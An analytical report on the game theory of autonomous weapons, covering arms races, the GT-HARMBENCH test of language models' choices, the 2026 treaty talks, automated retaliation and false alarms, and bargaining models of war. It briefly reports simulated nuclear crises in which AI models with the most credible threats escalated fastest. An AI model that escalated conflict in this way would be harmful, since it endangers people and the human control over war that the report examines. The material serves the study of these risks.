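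Some of the results follow closely from the assumptions. If two nations each want 10% more weapons than the other has, their stocks will grow until the money runs out, and if each is content with 90% as many, their stocks will shrink. In about two-thirds of the simulated races, at least one nation spent more than 46% of its GDP on its military, which Wilmes treats as extreme. Real governments would probably have negotiated or collapsed before that point. She also sampled the ranges evenly, without giving more weight to likely scenarios, so the 40% is not an estimate of the probability of an arms race.

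A does poorly in races for a similar reason. At the midpoints of the ranges, and before any saving from autonomy, the operators for one system cost A about 14 times as much as they cost B, while A's economy is only about eight times as large. These operators give A no advantage on the battlefield, because in this model they never stop a bad strike. Wilmes assumes that each step up the autonomy scale adds the same amount of effectiveness, though she doubts this is realistic. If A's operators prevented some bad strikes, as the fallible operator does in the earlier strike example, human control would put A at less of a disadvantage.

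Wilmes did not test a limit on both autonomy and numbers, which would address the shift she found. She thinks a limit on numbers would be unlikely to work because armies can easily adapt civilian drones. In her runs, A did best by cutting B off from funding, components and skilled researchers. When it did this, only 10% of runs became races, and A won 87% of them. But in the model these measures always succeed, cost nothing and cannot start a war, so the result is weak evidence for using them.

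### Asking language models to choose

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) present limits on autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma and ask language models what to do. The scenario is one of 1,535 that test how models handle conflicts and coordination problems. The researchers had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, pick out risks involving several parties from a public catalogue of AI risks, match them to six simple games and write a story for each pairing from both players' points of view. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by game without seeing the payoffs and agreed on 26.

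Each of 15 AI models received the two players' stories separately and chose an action for each player. Cobben and colleagues then checked whether the pair of actions gave the highest total payoff. It did in 61% of cases overall, with rates of 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 57% in the Stag Hunt and 77% in Chicken. Results varied much more between models than between these games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached the highest total payoff in 98% of cases and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

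In the weapons scenario, the defence minister of a mid-sized state has prototype drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister must either accept verifiable limits or deploy quickly, while the main rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy quickly.

These two answers match the models' usual responses to Prisoner's Dilemmas, so they reveal little about how either model responds to questions about weapons. They also cannot show which game real states are in. On average, risks that involved several parties fitted three of the six games, and GPT-5.1 had been asked to write this story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the reward for accelerating alone had been smaller, the minister's choice would have been a Stag Hunt.

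It is also unclear whether limiting is good advice for the minister. It counts as correct in the test because the total payoff is highest when both sides limit. But a state that followed Claude's advice against a rival that followed Grok's would get the worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues let different models play each other, scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

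The models' choices also depended on how the game was presented. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Given only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and no story, they chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. A ministry could therefore get different advice if it presented the same question as a table of payoffs instead of a story.

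The researchers also added promises, contracts and mediators to the stories for six of the models. In Chicken, telling each player that the other had promised to play safe raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and telling them that the other had signed a binding contract raised it to 38%. Game theory predicts this effect, because a player who expects the other to play safe does better by taking the risk. Across all six games, a mediator raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 points. However, the mediator recommended the cooperative action to each player, so the gain may reflect the models' willingness to follow advice more than the effect mediation would have between states.

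### The treaty talks up to November 2026

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this let the group go on collecting ideas without negotiating anything.

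Support for negotiations grew nonetheless. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states had done so, including 66 parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In discussing a paper that Brazil presented, Stop Killer Robots noted that some of the states calling for negotiations have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

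The wording of the draft affects how compliance could be checked. Before the group's March 2026 session, according to Reaching Critical Will, some participants objected that the text had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. If traceability included a secure record of who approved each attack, it would help inspectors tell whether a state was complying. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that they agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it should be legally binding.

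That question dominated the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's objections over procedure, and the talks ended on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

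The parties settled on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate.

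### Which game the states are playing

A state that is sure its rival will delegate should also delegate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but hold back in Chicken. Russia and Ukraine have both moved towards autonomy while fighting each other, and Carns treated the adversary's lack of limits as a reason for Britain to delegate too. This conduct does not fit Chicken, but it is weaker evidence of how a rival's behaviour affects a state's choice, because jamming gives an army a reason to delegate even if its enemy never does.

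Telling a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt requires seeing what a state does when it is confident that its rival is holding back. Nobody can observe this while compliance is so hard to check. Ukraine's position fits both games, since it would accept a common limit but has not waited for one before using autonomous weapons.

Opposition to binding rules is harder to explain, because in all three games both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual delegation. A government should therefore welcome a treaty that reliably bound its rival. It might still refuse if it doubted that anyone could catch the rival cheating, since it would then risk being the only one holding back. It might also refuse if it expected to stay ahead for years, because it would then compare the treaty's payoff of 3 with the 4 it could get by delegating alone.

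A government may also prefer a world in which everyone delegates. Cobben and colleagues call this game Deadlock and describe it as a counterpart of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If mutual delegation is worth 3 and mutual restraint only 1, better inspection cannot help, because restraint offers no shared gain to protect. A state that fears cheating has reason to ask for stronger inspection, while one in Deadlock has reason to resist any limit. Russia's procedural objections look more like Deadlock, though states delay talks for many reasons. The opposition of the United States and Israel to binding rules could fit either explanation.

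Counting the votes of other countries overstates the prospects for restraint, because a state with no plans to build autonomous weapons loses little by demanding a ban, and under the consensus rule the outcome depends on the least willing party. Wilmes concludes from her simulation that the weaker nation should encourage limits on autonomy because it wins more often under them. The Geneva conference counts against the implication that stronger and weaker rivals will take opposite sides, since Russia and the United States were on the same side there.

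The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a process outside the convention. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind them, but its members could penalize delegation, for example by refusing to trade in components. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty of more than 1, if it were certain, would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The members would still have to find out which states were delegating, and if they could expose only one in five, the penalty would have to be more than 5, which is greater than the whole payoff from delegating alone.

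## Automated response as a threat that cannot be withdrawn

A threat to retaliate against an armed attack has the same weakness as the threat to answer delegation with delegation in Chicken, because carrying out either threat hurts the state that made it. Retaliation cannot undo the attack and may lead to a worse war. A state can make its threat more credible by handing the decision to someone or something that will retaliate anyway.

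### Delegation as a way of being believed

The American economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An extortionist may hire a sadist because victims doubt that the extortionist would hurt them directly. A government may openly give authority to a commander known to be aggressive. Principals usually want agents who share their aims, but here they gain from choosing agents who do not, as long as the other side knows who is in charge.

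Economists later named the idea strategic delegation and applied it to firms. Suppose two firms with the same constant costs sell the same product, and the price falls linearly as their total output rises. If one owner visibly pays a manager partly for sales, the manager produces more and the rival does best to produce less. The owner's profit can rise by up to 12.5%. If both owners do this, total output rises, the price falls, and each earns 28% less than if neither had done it.

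In the experiments that Han and colleagues review, autonomous agents that play for people also seem to work as a commitment, because the people cannot change course halfway through the game or react emotionally to what others do.

### The retaliation game

Suppose an enemy decides whether to attack a state and, if it does, the state's leader decides whether to retaliate. The payoffs and all other numbers in the examples that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

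| Outcome | Enemy's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 100 | −100 |
| Attack followed by retaliation | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. After an attack, the leader loses 100 by holding back and 1,000 by retaliating, so the leader holds back. The enemy foresees this and attacks, because attacking yields 100 and not attacking yields 0. A promise to retaliate makes no difference, since it doesn't change the leader's payoffs.

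Now suppose the leader hands the decision to a machine that retaliates whenever it detects an attack. The enemy would lose 1,000 by attacking, so it does not attack and the machine never fires. The defender gets 0 instead of −100 because the leader gave up the choice of whether to retaliate.

An automated threat, like any commitment, deters only if the enemy knows about it in advance. The enemy must also believe that nobody will override the machine, because a leader who would not have chosen to retaliate will switch it off for the same reason. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and others, makes the general point that such commitments may be credible only "to the extent that a human cannot intervene". This gives states a reason to remove human control, but then nobody could stop the machine from retaliating after a false alarm.

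The enemy does not need to be certain that the machine will respond, however. If it puts the probability at *q*, an attack yields 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* on average. This is negative when *q* is above 1/11, so a perceived 9.1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose automation cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 5%, and the defender loses 100 if attacked. Automation then reduces the defender's expected loss from attack by 15. But the machine also has a 1% chance of responding to an attack that never happened and starting a war in which the defender loses 1,000, which adds an expected loss of 10. Automation therefore leaves the defender better off by 5 on average.

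If its rival automates too, an error by either machine starts a war that harms both. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so each state faces an expected loss of 19.9. The table shows each state's gain or loss compared with neither automating, with the first state's payoff listed first.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human control | 0, 0 | −10, 5 |
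| State automates | 5, −10 | −4.9, −4.9 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both states automate and each loses 4.9. The dilemma arises when each machine's chance of a false alarm is between about 0.75% and 1.5%. Below that range, both states gain from automating, and above it, neither would automate.

The calculation so far has counted every attack as a loss of 100, but in the retaliation game the machine would turn an attack into a war with a loss of 1,000. The remaining 5% chance of attack then adds 50 to the expected loss and false alarms add 10, for a total of 60, compared with 20 when the leader keeps control and never retaliates. Automation lowers the expected loss only if it reduces the chance of attack to below 1%.

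Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, find a similar danger in a formal model of a defender whose resolve the enemy cannot observe. A large enough penalty for backing down deters some challengers. But if others cannot be deterred, the penalty also commits the defender to wars it would have avoided by conceding.

Nobody knows the real false alarm rate, partly because there has been no nuclear war to provide realistic test data. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike in September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass it on. The paper also describes VRYAN, a Soviet program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. Its users fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears, and its bias contributed to a nuclear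 scare the same year. Errors of this kind are probably most likely in a crisis, when a false alarm is also most dangerous.

### Machines that respond to each other

The 1.99% figure assumes that the two machines err independently, but one machine may treat the other's response as a new attack. Suppose A's weapons return 1.5 times the fire they receive, and B's return 0.6 times. Each full exchange multiplies the level of fire by 0.9, so the fighting dies down. If B's engineers raise their setting to 0.8, each exchange multiplies it by 1.2, and after ten exchanges the fire is about six times as heavy. B's weapons still return less fire than they receive, so they would look restrained in B's own tests. Whether the fighting grows depends on the product of the two settings, and each side knows only its own. If an exchange takes a second, all ten take place in the time an operator who needs ten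 seconds per image spends on the first one.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) compares this danger to that of trading algorithms that respond to each other's sales by selling more, too fast for people to follow. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading erased about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes, before the market recovered. The comparison is imperfect, since weapons run out of ammunition and encounter their rivals far less often than trading programs do. But fewer encounters also mean fewer chances to find the fault beforehand. Leys doubts that experience will help much, because armies keep replacing their systems and lessons from two old systems may not apply to their successors.

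In one of his scenarios, an American drone classifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both systems and their logs, so neither government can find out why the systems acted as they did, and each accuses the other of starting the war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers a less direct route, in which autonomous weapons in a proxy war misidentify a target or attack a great power's forces. It judges it only "somewhat likely" that this route raises the risk of great-power war, partly because rivals de-escalated under high pressure during the Cold War.

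Stock exchanges can interrupt a crash by halting trading. A similar pause built into an automated weapons system would give commanders time to stop an exchange of fire, but it would also let a leader call off retaliation, and an enemy who knew this would find the threat less convincing.

### Whether automation steadies a crisis

The case for automated deterrence depends on the weapons doing what their owner has announced. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. He describes four situations, depending on whether the weapons are predictable and whether the defender has convinced the enemy that they are.

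| | Enemy is convinced | Enemy is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are predictable | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| Weapons are unpredictable | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if someone crosses it. A bluff works only until the enemy learns the truth. If the defender has tested good weapons in secret, the enemy may sail into a blockade without knowing that it works. He therefore favours open testing, even though it reveals information. But he also warns that unpredictable software and lower risks to soldiers could make escalation more likely. In a 2019 article that Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States may need an automated nuclear response because new missiles leave too little time to decide.

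Leys shows how a design that makes a threat credible can also start a war. He imagines the United States replacing its troops on the Korean border with robots. South Korea might then doubt that America would fight for it, since the American public would not demand revenge for destroyed robots. To make the commitment credible again, the Pentagon could program weapons to strike North Korea once enough of its soldiers crossed the border. South Korea would still worry that American commanders might call off the strike, so the weapons would have to cut all communication once triggered. A glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war that nobody could stop.

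Wars are also harder to end when weapons cannot be recalled. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships and then loses contact with them. Two weeks later the sides agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that is still out of contact sinks a cruiser, and China leaves the talks. Leys draws on Schelling's observation that a threat needs a credible assurance alongside it, since an enemy has no reason to give in if it will be attacked anyway.

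Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) also draws on Cold War experience and warns about the strategic risks of autonomous weapons. Leys is less uniformly pessimistic and suggests that the possibility of a malfunction could help leaders avoid war, because a government that does not want to retaliate can accept that an attack was an accident. A state that attacked on purpose could also claim that its weapons malfunctioned.

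Horowitz argues that the effect of an autonomous weapon depends on how much it speeds up the fighting and how much control people give up. *When Speed Kills*, the University of Oxford's abstract of a 2019 talk, describes how he applies this approach to arms races and the stability of deterrence. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. If leaders expect to lose within minutes, they have more reason to strike first, even if their threats to retaliate are credible.

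Sacks's most stable case assumes a reliable weapon and an enemy who understands it, while Leys's scenarios begin with a malfunction or a lost connection. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, and differ more over how often Sacks's conditions will hold.

The states most likely to automate may be the least likely to meet these conditions. According to NTI, Horowitz expects leaders to be more willing to automate parts of their nuclear forces if they are less sure those forces could survive a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite recent assurances from several governments. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as having policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear command.

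### Proving that nobody can intervene

In the retaliation game, a defender does best by keeping a hidden off switch and denying that it exists. If the enemy believes this, it is deterred from attacking, and a human can still stop a false alarm. But every defender would like to claim that it has no off switch, so the enemy has reason to doubt the claim.

Open testing is only a partial answer because, as with arms inspections, the owner can change the software afterwards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use. In theory, each side's program could read the other's code before acting, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that this idea has no practical applications yet.

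Disclosing the weapon's rule makes Sacks's tripwire stable, but it may also make the tripwire easier to defeat. An enemy that knows the rule may find a way around it, for example by stopping just outside a blockade's firing distance. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one.

A doubtful claim can deter if the possible war is bad enough. Suppose the enemy thinks there is a 75% chance that the system has a hidden off switch and the leader would use it. That leaves a 25% chance of retaliation, well above the 9.1% needed to deter an attack. But if retaliation would cost the enemy only 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to 50%, and that 25% chance is too low. A state would therefore need stronger proof for an automated blockade than for an automated nuclear force.

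The best-known precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, probably left a person in charge of the launch. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, if it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the system as automatic and largely irrevocable, but if Schwartz and Horowitz are right, it was closer to Schelling's commander than to a machine that fires on its own.

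An override may also make little difference if operators trust the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which the system shot down a British plane. The operators had one minute to override it but trusted it. Automation bias could therefore make a threat more credible even if the weapon has an override, although it also makes accidents more likely.

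### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's own solution was a threat that "leaves something to chance", which can work even if retaliation is not certain. He compared nuclear rivals to two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, and the other may give in because both might slip.

Partial automation can create such a risk. Suppose people can override the machine, and they stop nine in ten responses to false alarms and four in five responses to real attacks. In the remaining real attacks, there is no time to intervene or nobody left to decide. An enemy that attacks faces a 20% chance of retaliation, which is still enough to deter it if its payoffs are those in the retaliation game. Suppose the chance of attack is therefore 5%, the same as with full automation.

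| Who decides | Expected loss from attacks | Expected loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, who never retaliates | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Machine without an override | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Machine with an imperfect override | 14 | 1 | 15 |

The imperfect override does best because it usually prevents a war when deterrence fails or the warning is false. This depends on the enemy estimating the chance of retaliation correctly. An enemy who was sure that people would always intervene would attack, and war would follow one time in five.

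Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, concludes that the risks of using AI in this way outweigh any likely bargaining benefit. He argues that leaders tend to overestimate their control over a crisis, and that machine speed leaves them less time to show restraint. But he notes that when the danger is outside leaders' control, backing down may damage their reputation less because it is less a test of their will.

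Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated nuclear threats are more persuasive. They gave 800 British adults a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. For about half the respondents, President Putin kept the final decision, and for the rest a computer would launch automatically. Respondents judged nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat, and an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. Under that threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11% when Putin kept the decision. A second survey of about 1,060 people used wording that no longer stressed the computer's final say. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the red line was not statistically significant.

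A third survey, of 117 British members of Parliament, fits the retaliation game less well. The MPs estimated the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine points less willing to cross the red line when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down from a machine's threat. Under either explanation, the MPs need not have believed that a machine was more likely than a leader to retaliate.

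All three surveys told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was on, so the surveys did not address the difficulty of proving these claims. Moving from a vague warning to an explicit nuclear threat raised the MPs' estimate by about four points, while automating the threat added less than one.

Sawada and colleagues propose automating the signal instead of the retaliation. Before a state knows how much it will value what is at stake, it fixes a rule that links its later resolve to visible, costly steps, such as raising an alert or using up ammunition without hurting anyone. An algorithm could then carry out the steps, while the leader still decides whether to fight. Normally a signal must be expensive, or a state that intended to back down would copy it. Because the rule is fixed in advance, the leader cannot fake the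 signal later, so the signal can be cheap.

In the model, the defender still does better with a large enough cost of backing down, provided that the stake is large relative to the cost of war and certain other conditions hold. When no such cost is possible, the defender gets a higher payoff from the signalling rule, which also leads to fewer wars. But the enemy must still believe that nobody has tampered with the algorithm, which must somehow measure how much the state is willing to risk.

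*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models the trade-off between credible retaliation and false alarms for a coalition that votes on whether to respond. The same trade-off applies to a machine's sensors. Suppose each of four independent sensors detects 90% of real attacks and has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If any one of them can trigger a response, the system responds to almost every attack but has a 19% chance of a false alarm. If at least three must agree, it responds to 95% of attacks and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.05%. A state could reduce accidents this way without a human override, as long as a single fault or deception cannot affect several sensors at once.

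These formal models do not include two automated systems that respond to each other. Such interactions may undermine the assumption that credible threats prevent conflict. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the pair of AI models with the most credible threats was among the fastest to escalate. A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a charitable grants website, requests funding to build detailed models of how delegation leads to escalation or failed commitments, and claims that the field lacks them. The applicant has a financial interest in this claim, but the recent formal work does leave that gap.

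## Whether machines that spare soldiers make war more likely

The games between rival states treated the chance of war as fixed. But a government that can send machines instead of soldiers expects fewer deaths among its own troops, so it may be quicker to fight. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that replacing soldiers makes war more acceptable at home, and recommends requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. Wood (2022) rejects the claim that autonomous weapons will make war more likely and argues that states can use them as an alternative to war. Comparing the two positions requires a model of why states fight.

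### The bargaining model of war

Most wars end in some kind of settlement that the two sides could have agreed to beforehand, without losing lives and money in the war. A theory of war has to explain why they didn't. The standard account comes from a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) and *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) both apply his ideas to military automation.

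Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Fighting then yields *p* − *a* for A and 1 − *p* − *b* for B. If a peaceful deal gives A a share *x*, A prefers it to war when *x* > *p* − *a*, and B prefers it when 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*. Both therefore do better with any division in the range

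*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total cost that the two sides save by not fighting. Reducing that cost narrows the range but doesn't close it unless the cost falls to zero. If both sides know all the numbers and can rely on each other to keep a deal, they have no reason to fight.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, B holds all of it and A has a 50% chance of winning a war for it. (The numbers in this and the following examples are illustrative.) If A's losses from fighting would be 55, attacking yields −5 on average, so A won't attack even if B offers nothing. If machines cut those losses to 45, attacking yields 5, and A will attack unless B gives up at least 5. B would rather keep 95 than fight for an even chance of keeping 100, so it concedes 5, and A gains territory without a war. Lindsay expects the same when machines improve A's chance of winning,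 as long as both sides know about the improvement, with war becoming less likely but the stronger side extracting more by threatening it.

States cannot always bargain before an invasion. Suppose A must either leave a territory alone or try to seize all of it, in which case B resists or gives up. The result depends on how much harm a war would do to each side.

| | War costs B 55 | War costs B 45 |
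|---|---|---|
| War costs A 55 | A seizes the territory and B gives up | A stays out |
| War costs A 45 | A seizes the territory and B gives up | War |

When B's losses from war would be 55, resisting yields −5 and B surrenders. When they would be only 45, resisting yields 5, so B fights, and an attacker whose losses would still be 55 stays out. Machines that spare only the defender's soldiers therefore protect the defender. War breaks out only when both sides' losses fall this low. Each side then gets 5 on average, although splitting the territory would have given each 50.

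### What the two sides do not know

Even when states can bargain, they may not know how much the other side would lose by fighting. Suppose B can make one final offer but does not know how many soldiers A's machines would spare. A's losses from war would be either 15, in which case A will fight if offered less than 35, or 45, in which case A will accept 5. B thinks the larger losses are 60% likely. An offer of 35 always prevents war and leaves B with 65. An offer of 5 leaves B with 95 if A accepts and leads to war if A refuses.

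| What war costs B | B's payoff from offering 35 | B's average payoff from offering 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 65 | 59 | Peace |
| 15 | 65 | 71 | A 40% chance of war |

When B's own machines lower its cost of war, a failed bargain hurts B less, so it is more willing to risk a lower offer. Lowering A's costs has the same effect. If both of A's possible costs fell by 10 while B's stayed at 45, B would risk the lower offer when it was 62.5% sure, rather than 67% sure, that A's cost was the higher one.

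A could tell B that its cost is low, but it would have the same reason to say so if its cost were high. Lindsay adds that many plans for military AI depend on secrecy and surprise, and revealing a secret weapon lets the enemy prepare for it. Automation can therefore make a state stronger without making its rival more willing to concede.

The costs of war can also make a peaceful settlement possible when the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side puts its own chance of winning a territory worth 100 at 70%, each expects to gain 70 from war before costs, for a total of 140. Some division of the territory will satisfy both if their combined costs are above 40, but none will if the costs are lower. The two sides can easily disagree in this way when new weapons have never been used in a war.

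Lowering the costs of war also makes it harder to keep peace with a rising rival. Gartzke describes how a state that is growing stronger may accept a deal now and insist on better terms later. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% when its drone factories open. After that, B can expect to keep at most 20 + *a*, while fighting now yields 50 − *b*. If a war would settle the dispute for good and the factories open soon, B does better to fight now whenever the combined costs, *a* + *b*, are below 30.

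War can become more frequent and still do less harm overall. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when technology strongly favours the defender, because peace then requires few weapons. They do worst when it strongly favours neither side, because deterring an attack then takes a large arsenal. When technology strongly favours the attacker, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. The model varies the advantage of attacking, not the number of soldiers that machines spare, but in both cases the harm depends on how destructive wars are as well as how often they happen. For example, if machines doubled the chance of war from 10% to 20% but cut each side's loss in a war from 90 to 30, each side's expected loss would fall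 from 9 to 6.

That calculation leaves out people whose deaths neither government counts. If each government loses 30 in a war and people in a third country suffer harm worth 80, the total loss per war is 140, down from 260 before the change with the same harm to third parties. The expected total still rises from 26 to 28 because war is more likely, although each government considers itself better off. An article from the Australian defence forum The Forge, *autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation*, raises the related danger of moral hazard among decision-makers.

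### A confrontation over a third country

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy submitted in August 2023 and released in July 2026, applies game theory to a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would make America's competitors slightly more willing to use force against a third country.

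The earlier example shows why a slight change can be enough to cause an attack. An attacker with an even chance of winning 100 and a war cost of 55 is only 5 short of breaking even. It will attack if its chance of winning rises to 56%, if its cost falls to 49 or if its leader expects a political gain worth 6. If the war cost 90, three changes of the same size would not make it worthwhile even together. New weapons therefore have the most effect in disputes where the attacker was already close to fighting.

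The dissertation recommends that the United States pursue technology that improves its chances of success and lowers the cost of mobilisation, rather than the economic cost of fighting. This is meant to make American commitments more credible and so deter aggression. A small game, which is much simpler than a real confrontation and does not come from the dissertation, gives one reason why lowering the two costs might have different effects.

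Suppose an aggressor threatens a third country. A guarantor decides whether to mobilise, and the aggressor then attacks or withdraws. If it attacks, the guarantor can choose to fight only if it has mobilised. The country is worth 100 to the aggressor, and its independence is worth 60 to the guarantor. Each side would have an even chance of winning a war, in which the aggressor would suffer losses of 55 and the guarantor losses of 20.

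Once mobilised, the guarantor would fight, because an even chance of saving the country is worth 30 and fighting costs 20. The aggressor would get −5 from such a war, so it withdraws. Since the guarantor never has to fight, it is willing to mobilise at any cost below 60. If mobilising costs 70, it does not mobilise and the country falls. Cutting that cost to 50 would save the country, but cutting the cost of fighting from 20 to 5 would not.

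The advice fails if the guarantor is unwilling to fight. With a fighting cost of 40, it would not fight even after mobilising, so the aggressor would ignore its troops however little it cost to mobilise them. The guarantor would need to bring the cost of fighting below 30 or improve its chance of success. Raising that chance from 50% to 70% makes fighting worth 42, which exceeds the cost of 40, and lowers the aggressor's payoff from −5 to −25. The same improvement would deter even an aggressor whose machines had cut its own cost to 45, because its payoff from war would fall from 5 to −15.

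In this game the aggressor knows the guarantor's payoffs, so the guarantor has no need to signal its resolve. Without that knowledge, easier mobilisation could be a disadvantage. Lindsay lists mobilisation among the costly signals of resolve, but it stops being one if sending a fleet of machines costs almost nothing.

The dissertation also surveyed Russian public opinion. In its scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, and moral arguments could influence support the most. This is evidence against the political-benefit mechanism in Russia, at least if the benefit is supposed to come from public approval. It is weaker evidence about the other two mechanisms, and a government that does not depend on public approval may still value lower losses.

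Research on Americans gives more reason to expect an effect. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, describe a large literature finding that the American public supports interventions that are cheap and likely to succeed. Their experiment tests whether the local population's consent also matters, and challenges the view that Americans are prudent about war but not principled. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that existing experiments on these weapons survey almost only Americans and often use "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Support for a robot strike on a terrorist camp might not extend to a robot invasion of a neighbouring country.

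### Why human exposure still matters

Gartzke doubts that machines can fully replace soldiers in war, because soldiers also show how much their country is willing to lose. In the bargaining model, fighting can end once both sides agree on what further fighting would bring, which requires them to learn about each other's strength and resolve. A battle between robots reveals whose robots are better, but it reveals little about resolve unless the robots are expensive compared with the stakes. Gartzke contrasts this with a Star Trek episode in which two planets fight by computer simulation and citizens the computer lists as casualties report to be killed. Such a war would reveal resolve but not military strength.

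Suppose an enemy does not know whether a state has 100 at stake or only 10. The state would lose 30 by sending soldiers but only 5 by sending machines. Only a state with 100 at stake would send soldiers, so the enemy can infer from their arrival that the stakes are high. A state would send machines in either case, so the enemy learns nothing from seeing machines and may hold out in the hope that the stakes are low.

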